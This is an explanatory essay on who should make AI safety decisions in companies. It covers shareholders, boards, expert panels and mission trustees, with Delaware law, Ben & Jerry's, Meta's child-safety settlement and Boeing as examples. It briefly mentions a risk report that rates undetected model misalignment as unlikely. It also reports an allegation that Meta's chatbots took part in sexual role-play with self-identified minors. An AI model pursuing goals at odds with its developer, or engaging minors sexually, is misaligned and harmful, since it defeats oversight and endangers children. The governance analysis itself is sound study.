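# Who should decide AI safety questions in companies: expert panels, boards of directors or shareholders

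## Who holds power in a company and what a safety decision involves

A safety decision is a choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or halt an AI model in view of the harm it could do. Companies that develop advanced AI models make such decisions more than once in the life of each model. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the pause in an essay that day by saying that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development.

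Someone has to make the final decision on an AI safety question, and people disagree about whether it should be shareholders, directors, scientists, independent trustees, employees or the general public. Their arguments depend on how companies distribute power and on what a safety decision involves.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company's shares, which give them a claim on its profits. They elect a board of directors, which has legal authority over the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business day to day with other senior managers. The rules differ between countries and, in the United States, between states. Delaware's rules matter a great deal for AI because Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are both Delaware companies.

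Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders elect directors once a year, with one vote for each share unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. If a company skips the election, a shareholder or director can ask a court to order one. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove a director at any time, without giving a reason. But if a company divides its board into groups that come up for election in different years, shareholders normally need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director early.

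By law, however, the board manages the business, not the shareholders. The textbook on OpenCasebook, an online library of legal teaching material, describes the idea that shareholders "own and run the business" as a popular mistake. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its company law. Ordinary business decisions do not need their consent, and nothing in these rules gives them a vote on whether to release a model.

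Boards in turn leave most decisions to executives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it measures, at what thresholds it acts, and who decides. Under it, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about release, and then inform the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on release, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

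These executives' authority over the decision depends on the board. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the policy that gives them their role, and a board can replace a chief executive whose judgement it dislikes. Few documents set out what happens in a dispute, though. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 did not make clear who has the final say over a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

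### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it serves. *The Delaware Way* explains that loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests before those of the company and its shareholders, or to break the law for profit. Care requires them to inform themselves and to read critically what managers give them. Under the business judgement rule, courts will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. A board that studies the evidence therefore has little to fear from a court, whether it delays a model at great expense or releases it.

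Directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They consider harm to outsiders mostly when it could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, while Alphabet and Microsoft are ordinary companies. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its public benefit status after about a year.

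The first court ruling on what the balancing duty means came on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private company short of cash agreed to a financing deal that raised its investors' stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, saying it had not properly tested the market for a better offer. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders when they sell control of it. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance all three interests, and dismissed the claims.

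The ruling protects a board that gives up money for safety, but the statute does little to make a board do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone injured by a model could not bring such a suit without holding that stake. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, makes the general point that a company's legal form gives discretion but does not direct how it is used.

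### How share classes separate votes from ownership

A company can issue several share classes, which are categories of shares with their own voting and economic rights, and so give some owners far more votes than their money would buy. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, lists about 2.196 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B thus makes up roughly 13 per cent of the shares:

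342 million ÷ (342 million + 2,196 million) ≈ 0.13

and roughly 61 per cent of the votes:

3,424 million ÷ (3,424 million + 2,196 million) ≈ 0.61

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the votes. Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) describes the same ten-to-one voting ratio in SpaceX's plan for its stock-market listing, which left Musk with most of the high-vote shares. At a company like this, leaving a decision to shareholders can mean leaving it to one person who also manages the business.

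Share classes can also divide control of the board. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one class the right to elect certain directors, and normally only that class can remove them without cause. Shares in that class need not have any financial value. Anthropic used this arrangement to let a trust with no financial stake in the company choose a majority of its directors.

### The steps of a release decision

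Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants to sell access to it. Its staff first measure the danger by running tests, which the industry calls evaluations, to find out whether the model can, for instance, discover and exploit unknown software flaws or help a beginner make a biological weapon. The tests are proxies for that danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of it. Whether a capability exists is a factual question, but it can be hard to answer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI that automates AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

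A test score means little until someone sets a threshold, the level of danger at which the company must act. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Experiments can't determine that the cutoff should be 50 deaths. The wording of a threshold can also involve this kind of choice. One of OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons begins where a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If the company instead compared each model with the current year's tools, every new model would look less dangerous, because its predecessors already give part of the same help. Experts can explain what a given threshold would catch, but where to put it depends on how much harm people are willing to risk.

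The next part of the decision concerns safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users and protection against theft of the model. Whether determined attackers could get round them is again a question of fact, but the answer depends on the future behaviour of people who are trying to hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of an expert answer. It rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in the company's models, meaning goals at odds with what their developer intended, as "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, the report rates the resulting catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

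Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, and someone must accept or refuse it. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it documents its reasons when it finds the risk acceptable. Anthropic's policy calls for a "risk-benefit determination", an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. Much of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on people who are neither owners nor customers of the company. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. A specialist can estimate the size of the harm, but the estimate does not settle whether the company may impose it on outsiders.

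Refusing the risk also has drawbacks. A delay reduces the company's revenue and keeps a useful product from its customers, and rivals may move ahead. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 around that last concern. Earlier versions committed the company to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Part of this argument is a forecast about competitors, which evidence could support or undermine. The rest is a judgement about how much danger a company may add now to keep its influence over the future. The new version leaves room for caution, since Anthropic paused its general releases nine months later.

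Measuring the danger and judging the safeguards are thus mainly factual tasks, where experts have their strongest claim to decide. Setting thresholds and accepting residual risk are mainly value judgements, and knowing biology or computer security gives nobody a special right to make them for others. Assessing the cost of delay involves both facts and values. Anthropic's reports follow a similar order, with factual information before the risk analysis and the risk-benefit determination, although the company's internal experts draft the whole document.

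The line is less clear in practice than that division suggests. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. That rule is sensible for many purposes, but it also involves deciding that needless restrictions are less bad than a missed danger. Two equally competent scientists could look at the same results and report them differently, one as "no evidence of danger" and the other as "danger not excluded". Whoever chooses the wording, or the burden of proof behind it, makes part of the value judgement.

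### What powers a body can hold

An expert panel, a board and a trust can all "oversee" safety while holding very different powers. The table ranks these powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Give an opinion that the decider may ignore | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to the leadership |
| To demand information | Obtain briefings, documents or an outside review | Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, under a change that Anthropic made in April 2026 |
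| To approve | Withhold a consent that a plan needs | Anthropic's board and trustees must approve a risk report that leans heavily on comparison with rivals' models |
| To veto | Stop an action that others have approved | A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, as Stokel-Walker reports |
| To appoint and remove | Choose and dismiss the people who decide | Shareholders elect directors, and directors appoint the chief executive |

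Rights of approval and veto are similar, but if the body holding the right does nothing, a plan that needs approval is blocked and a plan subject to veto goes ahead. A right of approval often covers only certain cases, and the executives may judge whether a case qualifies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the approval that Anthropic requires from its board and trustees as a commitment for "special cases". A veto-holder can step in without being asked, but only if somebody keeps it informed. Every stronger power on the list is worth much less without information.

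The power to appoint and remove people is strong but slow. Its holder does not decide on any particular model, and a model may have been out for months by the time a new board takes office. Still, executives have reason to anticipate the wishes of anyone who can replace them.

Company law also limits who may hold these powers. A Delaware board can delegate its authority to a committee only if all the members are directors. Outside experts may advise the board, and the law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. The firmest way to give outsiders a power that binds the board is to write it into the charter, which may assign the board's functions to other people.

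### The candidates

An "elected" board is usually one that shareholders elect. Employees can also elect directors, as the law requires at large companies in Germany and several other European countries, and in principle the public could too.

If shareholders had the last word, the company's owners would vote on safety decisions or on the rules for making them. An ordinary board of directors would decide on dangerous models under its fiduciary duty, as it does on other major matters. An expert safety panel consists of people chosen for their knowledge of the risk, and its decisions may be advisory or binding. Mission trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors or override investors for a stated purpose. A board elected by employees or the public would answer to people who build the models or live with their effects, whether or not they own shares.

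## The case for giving shareholders the last word

One argument for giving shareholders the last word is that they lose money whether a company is too careless or too cautious. If it releases a dangerous model and the damage ruins the company, they lose what they invested. If it holds back a harmless model for a year, they lose that year's profit from the model. They therefore have a reason to want good decisions, and they can vote out directors who keep making bad ones.

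The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of this view in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He treated an executive as the owners' employee, whose job is to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He compared spending company money on a social goal to a tax, because the money belongs to other people, whether it comes from shareholders' profits, customers' prices or employees' wages. Governments may tax because voters can remove them, he argued, but nobody elected the executive to do it. Shareholders who care about a cause can support it with their own money.

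Profit also gives shareholders a single test of managers' performance. A manager who must serve profit, safety and humanity together can excuse failure at one by pointing to another. On this view, directors who answer to shareholders should hold back a model when the danger to the company outweighs the revenue, and governments should deal with harm to everyone else by banning it or making the company pay for it.

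### Why Fried and Reiter distrust people who can override investors

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, apply this concern about unaccountable power to AI companies. They find it odd that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from people who want a return, then let mission trustees, whom Fried and Reiter call "self-appointed mission guardians", decide how much of that return to give up so that AI benefits humanity.

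Fried and Reiter argue that a company that gives power to independent guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors won't do so, and that the guardians can stand in for society. They dispute the last belief, calling such guardians "agents without principals". Investors can measure profit, so they can reward or dismiss managers based on it. Nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so no contract can reward a guardian for pursuing it well. Nobody outside the group can dismiss a guardian for pursuing it badly, either.

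Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' money and its founders and staff often own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that people who lose nothing when the company suffers, and whom nobody can remove, may also do too much. Such guardians may misjudge their own power or pursue a personal cause, and end up hurting both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter also doubt that one or two guarded companies would help society much, since unguarded rivals would take whatever business the guarded ones gave up.

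Their conclusion is narrower than Friedman's. They want investors to keep the power to dismiss whoever decides, as a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can do with its trust, but they don't propose that shareholders vote on models. Their evidence comes from an ice cream company and OpenAI, where investors could not dismiss the guardians. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

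### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it for profit and progressive causes. They kept control through a special share class after the company sold shares to the public. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50 per cent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company.

To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board. Independent directors held nine of its eleven seats. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director. Unilever filled the other two seats, one of them with the chief executive. It kept control of finance and operations, while the independent directors took charge of the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. They could block a licence for the trademark if they reasonably judged that it would damage the brand. The agreement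 listed eleven mission priorities, including sustainable farming, charity and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows. The company's articles described the mission as progressive but "nonpartisan".

For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors later said that in 2008 they had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because it would have devastated the local economy. If so, the arrangement worked as intended at least once.

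Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever split publicly over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. From around 2014 campaigners pressed the board to end those sales, and in 2020 the directors told management to plan for an end to sales in the settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements while continuing in Israel. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC News that the statement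 did not reflect their position.

Politicians in both main American parties opposed boycotts of Israel, and more than 30 states had laws against dealing with companies that took part. At least half a dozen states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including $111 million of shares held by New York's fund. Zinger sued, as did a group of Unilever's investors. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. It is hard to tell how much of this the directors caused. Unilever published disappointing results in the month of the announcement, as rising commodity prices cut into its margins. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK had also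 hurt him.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not protect its social mission either. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, by giving him ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever and won a settlement that required it to give $5 million to human rights groups and buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and censoring their statements. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors went to court in early 2026 to challenge the changes.

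Fried and Reiter are right that the directors hurt investors and got the reverse of what they wanted. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.) It is less clear that a lack of accountability explains the second result. The directors failed because Unilever still controlled the business and could hand the brand to Zinger without them. A board with full power over the company could have ended the sales, whatever the cost to Unilever. The reversal may therefore be better evidence of a problem with split control than with guardians, and Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power.

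The evidence is also thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever combined investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests, and only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI gave investors no way to remove the guardians. A stubborn board at Ben & Jerry's could at worst cost Unilever money, whereas one at an AI company might prevent a catastrophe or fail to prevent one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity, and write that they do not know whether having guardians whom investors cannot remove is good for society at OpenAI.

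### Harm that falls on other people

The main objection to shareholder control is that shareholders do not pay for most of the harm a dangerous model could do. Take an invented company worth $1 trillion. Releasing its new model now, rather than after more safety work, would earn an extra $20 billion. It would also carry a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people. For the shareholders, the average result is a gain:

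$20 billion − 0.5% × $1 trillion = $20 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion

Everyone else loses 0.5 per cent of $10 trillion, or $50 billion on average. Society, including the shareholders, is $35 billion worse off. Well-informed directors who served their shareholders faithfully would still release the model, and better experts wouldn't change their minds, because nobody in the example has made a factual mistake.

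Friedman would answer that the law should make the company pay for the harm. That works for moderate damage but not here, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of harm, and shareholders of a limited company can lose no more than they invested. In the calculation above, the disaster already costs them their whole investment, so no court could add to their loss. A government could forbid the release in advance, but then the government would have the last word.

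In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that Milton Friedman took too narrow a view of what shareholders want, since many care about other people as well as money. Friedman's advice that companies should pursue profit and leave shareholders to give to charity works only if charity can repair a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, and no donation can undo an epidemic. Hart and Zingales therefore proposed that companies let shareholders vote on policy.

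In the invented example, this would take little goodwill. A shareholder with a $10 million stake owns one hundred-thousandth of the company, and would gain $150,000 on average from the early release while outsiders lost $50 billion. If their vote settled the matter, they should choose delay if they would give up $3 to spare strangers a loss of $1 million.

But most of the people whose money is at stake don't vote. They own shares through pension and index funds, whose managers vote for them and are legally bound mainly to serve their financial interests. The Ben & Jerry's case also poses a problem for the theory. State pension funds sold their Unilever shares for reasons other than returns, but they did so because state legislatures had told them to, not because anyone had asked the pensioners.

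The other reply does not depend on goodwill. Many large investors own a slice of almost every listed company, so they would also lose money if a disaster damaged banks, airlines and shops. Suppose $6 trillion of the $10 trillion in outside harm falls on other listed companies. Investors who own the whole market then lose $15 billion on average from early release, and should want delay for selfish reasons. The table shows the three points of view and the chance of disaster at which each group would switch from release to delay.

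| Point of view | Gain from early release | Average loss from disaster | Balance | Prefers delay if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own shareholders | $20 billion | 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion | +$15 billion | 2% |
| Investors who own the whole market | $20 billion | 0.5% × $7 trillion = $35 billion | −$15 billion | about 0.29% |
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | 0.5% × $11 trillion = $55 billion | −$35 billion | about 0.18% |

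The argument that a careful developer must keep up with careless ones is also weaker for shareholders who own the whole market. If a delay at one listed company sends its customers to another, an investor who owns both loses little and could reasonably want all the developers to slow down.

Investors still ignore the $4 trillion of harm to people and things outside the stock market, so if the risk were, say, 0.25 per cent, they would release a model that society would want held back. They also lack the votes to act on their interest at several of the important companies.

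### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders raise policy questions mainly through shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that an investor puts on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. In the United States, most proposals are requests that the board can decline to follow even if they pass.

Shareholder support for AI proposals is low and falling. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which received the overwhelming majority of such proposals. Average support at the three companies fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4 per cent, for a proposal at Amazon requesting a report on how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets. An AI proposal at IBM got 2.4 per cent,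 according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

At Alphabet and Meta, these totals include the founders' votes, which come from shares that carry ten votes each. Neither company publishes results by share class, but they can be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, assumes that every ten-vote share backed the board and subtracts those votes. For Meta, *Meta AGM Results* subtracts Mark Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes. Subtracting them also from the roughly 5.18 billion votes present, a total calculated from the share counts in Webull's *Meta Shareholders Reject Proposal On Dual Class Capital Structure*, gives a minimum for everyone else's support.

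| Proposal in 2026 | All votes | Estimate without the founders' share class or votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta: report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 10.2% | about 30% or more |
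| Meta: assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | about 19% or more |
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Founders' votes therefore made shareholder concern about AI look much smaller than it was, though that concern did not reach a majority on any of these questions. Almost all outside shareholders at Alphabet wanted equal votes, but most still sided with the board on AI. Glass Lewis interprets the results as a sign that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone shows them a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The two proposals about who should oversee AI did especially badly. The one at Alphabet got 3.7 per cent, and the one at Amazon, for an AI advisory council focused on workers, got 0.001 per cent.

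This counts against the hope that investors with a stake in the whole market will restrain companies, but it doesn't settle the matter. The proposals asked for reports, assessments and committee duties. None asked a company to delay a model or accept less risk, so nobody knows how investors would vote on that. They would also struggle to vote well, because they vote at annual meetings while companies release models every few months. They would need the evidence that the company's own staff rely on, and some of it would help attackers if thousands of investors could read it.

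Even getting a question onto the ballot has become harder. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, used to tell companies whether they thought a proposal could be left out. For 2026 they largely stopped, and submissions at US companies fell from 951 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. It tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none went to a vote. An Alphabet proposal for formal board oversight of AI may have had some effect before anyone voted. The company opposed it partly on the grounds that it had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025.

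### What shareholder control means when a founder has the votes

Friedman describes the executive as an employee whom the owners can dismiss, but at three of the companies that develop advanced AI, executives or founders hold the deciding votes themselves. Zuckerberg alone can decide any shareholder vote at Meta, and Musk holds most of the high-vote shares at SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in 2026. At Alphabet, Larry Page holds 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent, so the two founders can decide any vote, but only together. Their power comes from ten-vote shares, which make up 6.9 per cent of the company. Another 45 per cent of its shares, the class that Alphabet gives to employees, carry no vote.

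Outside shareholders at Alphabet can't remove the directors, which takes away much of the appeal of giving shareholders the last word. John Hennessy, who chairs the company's governance committee, won re-election in 2026 with 85 per cent of all votes, but with an estimated 54 per cent excluding the ten-vote shares. Even if the second figure had been 20 per cent, the founders' votes would have kept him on the board.

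A founder with many votes and few shares also controls the company while bearing only a small part of its losses. Fried and Reiter point out that when Cohen and Greenfield controlled Ben & Jerry's, they had reason to back a favourite cause whenever their satisfaction outweighed their own share of the lost profit. Zuckerberg holds roughly 13 per cent of Meta's shares, so when he gives up a dollar of its profit for a purpose of his own, other shareholders bear about 87 cents. A founder could use that freedom to pay for unusual caution, but he could equally use it to win a race that he cares about for reasons other than money. Nobody can vote him out in either case, which is Fried and Reiter's complaint about guardians.

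Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), which urges Meta's shareholders to back a resolution, alleges that Meta loosened the limits on its AI chatbots to attract more traffic and that Zuckerberg overruled staff who objected. It cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found the chatbots taking part in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as minors. If the account is right, Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, made that safety decision personally.

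### Meta's child-safety settlement

For years, outside shareholders pressed Meta for more caution on child safety, with proposals that included requests for targets and published figures. By Proxy Impact's count, a majority of the shareholders outside management voted for such proposals every year from 2021 to 2024 (56, 57, 54 and 59 per cent). All of them failed because of Zuckerberg's votes. One that asked for annual targets and figures received 18.46 per cent of the total vote, according to *Child Safety Online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page kept by the investor network PRI.

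In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. Meta's shares fell 8 per cent. On the day of the second verdict, the company filed a bonus plan worth up to $900 million for senior executives, tied to a rise in its share price. In May investors voted on whether Meta should study linking executives' pay to child safety. Only 3.4 per cent of votes were in favour, or about 10 per cent or a little more without Zuckerberg's. So most outside shareholders rejected the idea too, perhaps because it concerned pay rather than published safety figures.

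Meta settled eight days after a trial brought by the states opened on 18 August. The main deal, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate deal with Texas is worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026). It accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use, a ban on showing them like counts, and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states, according to the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Roughly 30 per cent of the money depends on rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms, according to Mondaq's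 *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, and the feed that Meta designed to hold users' attention remains the default.

Outside shareholders look far-sighted, since they had asked for evidence about a danger that later cost the company billions. No one can know whether publishing the figures would have led Meta to change its products. The size of the penalty also matters, because in Friedman's division of labour the law gives shareholders a reason to care about outsiders. Spread over ten years, the main deal costs Meta at most about $1.7 billion a year. Proxy Impact's estimate that a European fine of 6 per cent of turnover could reach $12 billion implies annual revenue of around $200 billion, so the payments come to less than 1 per cent of revenue. State governments that had taken Meta to court obtained the time limits and the auditor five years after most of its outside shareholders first voted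 for a child-safety proposal.

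## The case for an ordinary board of directors

Meta's outside shareholders could ask for figures on child safety, but they could not read the company's confidential research or overrule its managers. Directors have the authority to do both. In an ordinary company, the board is the only body with the combined power to call for a model's test results, postpone its release, fund more safety work and dismiss a chief executive who resists.

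Directors also have to weigh the costs of a decision against its risks. A safety team has reason to focus mainly on preventing accidents and a sales team on releasing the product on time, but the board both approves the budget and answers for accidents. If directors weigh these badly, shareholders can vote them out, and courts can sometimes hold them liable. On this view, AI companies need a board that does its existing job more than they need a new institution.

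### Two theories of the board

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, calls his theory "director primacy". In a 2003 article he argued that the board hires capital from shareholders much as it hires labour from employees, and that directors are not really the shareholders' agents. A large company has thousands of owners with different information and different aims, so it needs one body that can settle questions. Bainbridge accepts that directors should aim to make shareholders richer. But he warns against holding directors to account too closely, because if courts or shareholders can overturn any decision they dislike, they become the real decision-makers. He has also argued that small groups tend to do better than individuals at tasks that need critical judgement, which is a reason to give a hard release decision to a board and not to the chief executive alone.

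In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), the economist Margaret Blair and the law professor Lynn Stout argued that the people who contribute to a company all gain by handing control to a board that none of them commands, which they called a "mediating hierarch". Engineers spend years learning a company's systems, and investors put in money that they can't easily take out. No contract can settle in advance how to share what they produce together, and each group would fear exploitation if another were in charge. Blair and Stout saw directors' distance from shareholders, which Friedman would see as a fault, as the reason to have a board.

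A board that mediates could be useful in an AI company when investors want revenue and safety researchers threaten to resign. Blair and Stout's theory is less useful to the public, because their team includes only people who contribute something to the company. A person who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have dealt with its developer. Bainbridge would protect outsiders through general laws, such as safety regulation, without changing directors' duties.

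### How the law makes a board pay attention

The business judgement rule protects careful decisions, but it does not apply when a board never considers a danger, because the board has made no decision. The duty of oversight covers such cases.

William Allen, head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out this duty in 1996, when he approved a settlement involving the health-care company Caremark. The company had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to such problems. He called a claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

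In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach. Under the resulting test, as Zurn (2021) summarised it in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In both cases the directors must have known they were failing in their duty, so carelessness is not enough. The bank in *Stone* had a reporting system that did not work well, and its shareholders lost.

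Claims became somewhat easier in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about a listeria outbreak at the Texan ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to Mondaq, three customers died, and the company recalled all its products and needed rescue financing to survive. A lower court had dismissed the shareholder's case because it held that he was complaining about how well the controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. As JD Supra explains, the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing about food risks from managers and no schedule for discussing them. Nominal compliance with the food regulator's rules did not make up for this. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the court expected its board to be especially rigorous about it.

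| Case | What went wrong | Result for the shareholders who sued | Paid to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caremark* (1996) | Alleged payments for patient referrals | Settlement with changes to compliance procedures | Nothing |
| *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) | A bank failed to report suspicious transactions and paid $50 million in fines and penalties | Lost | Nothing |
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | Contaminated ice cream killed three people | Won the right to proceed, then settled | $60 million |
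| *Boeing* (2021) | Two crashes killed 346 people | Won the right to proceed, then settled | $237.5 million |

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* extends this reasoning to AI. It argues that once juries hold companies liable for products that harm users, as a Los Angeles jury did with Meta and YouTube in March 2026, user safety becomes mission critical and boards must monitor it. It cites a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to beat a competitor's launch. Delaware's judges would still have to accept the argument, but directors would find it hard to deny that safety is central to a company like Anthropic, which warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

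However, the duty only requires directors to pay attention to the danger, and they are free to decide how to respond. Directors who discuss the danger seriously and then approve the release have probably met the duty.

### What Boeing's board did not monitor

Boeing is the closest thing to a test of a board that neglected a dangerous product and then reformed itself. Most of the details come from the shareholders' complaint, which the judge had to accept as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. The case settled before trial, so no court checked them.

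In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a fuel-efficient Airbus model, and its board approved a version of the 737 with larger engines. Three people who attended the meeting said no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The board left the rest of the project to the chief executive. The engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor of a kind that often failed, and managers rejected a proposal from engineers for detecting false readings, partly because of cost. Boeing found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed they would respond within four.

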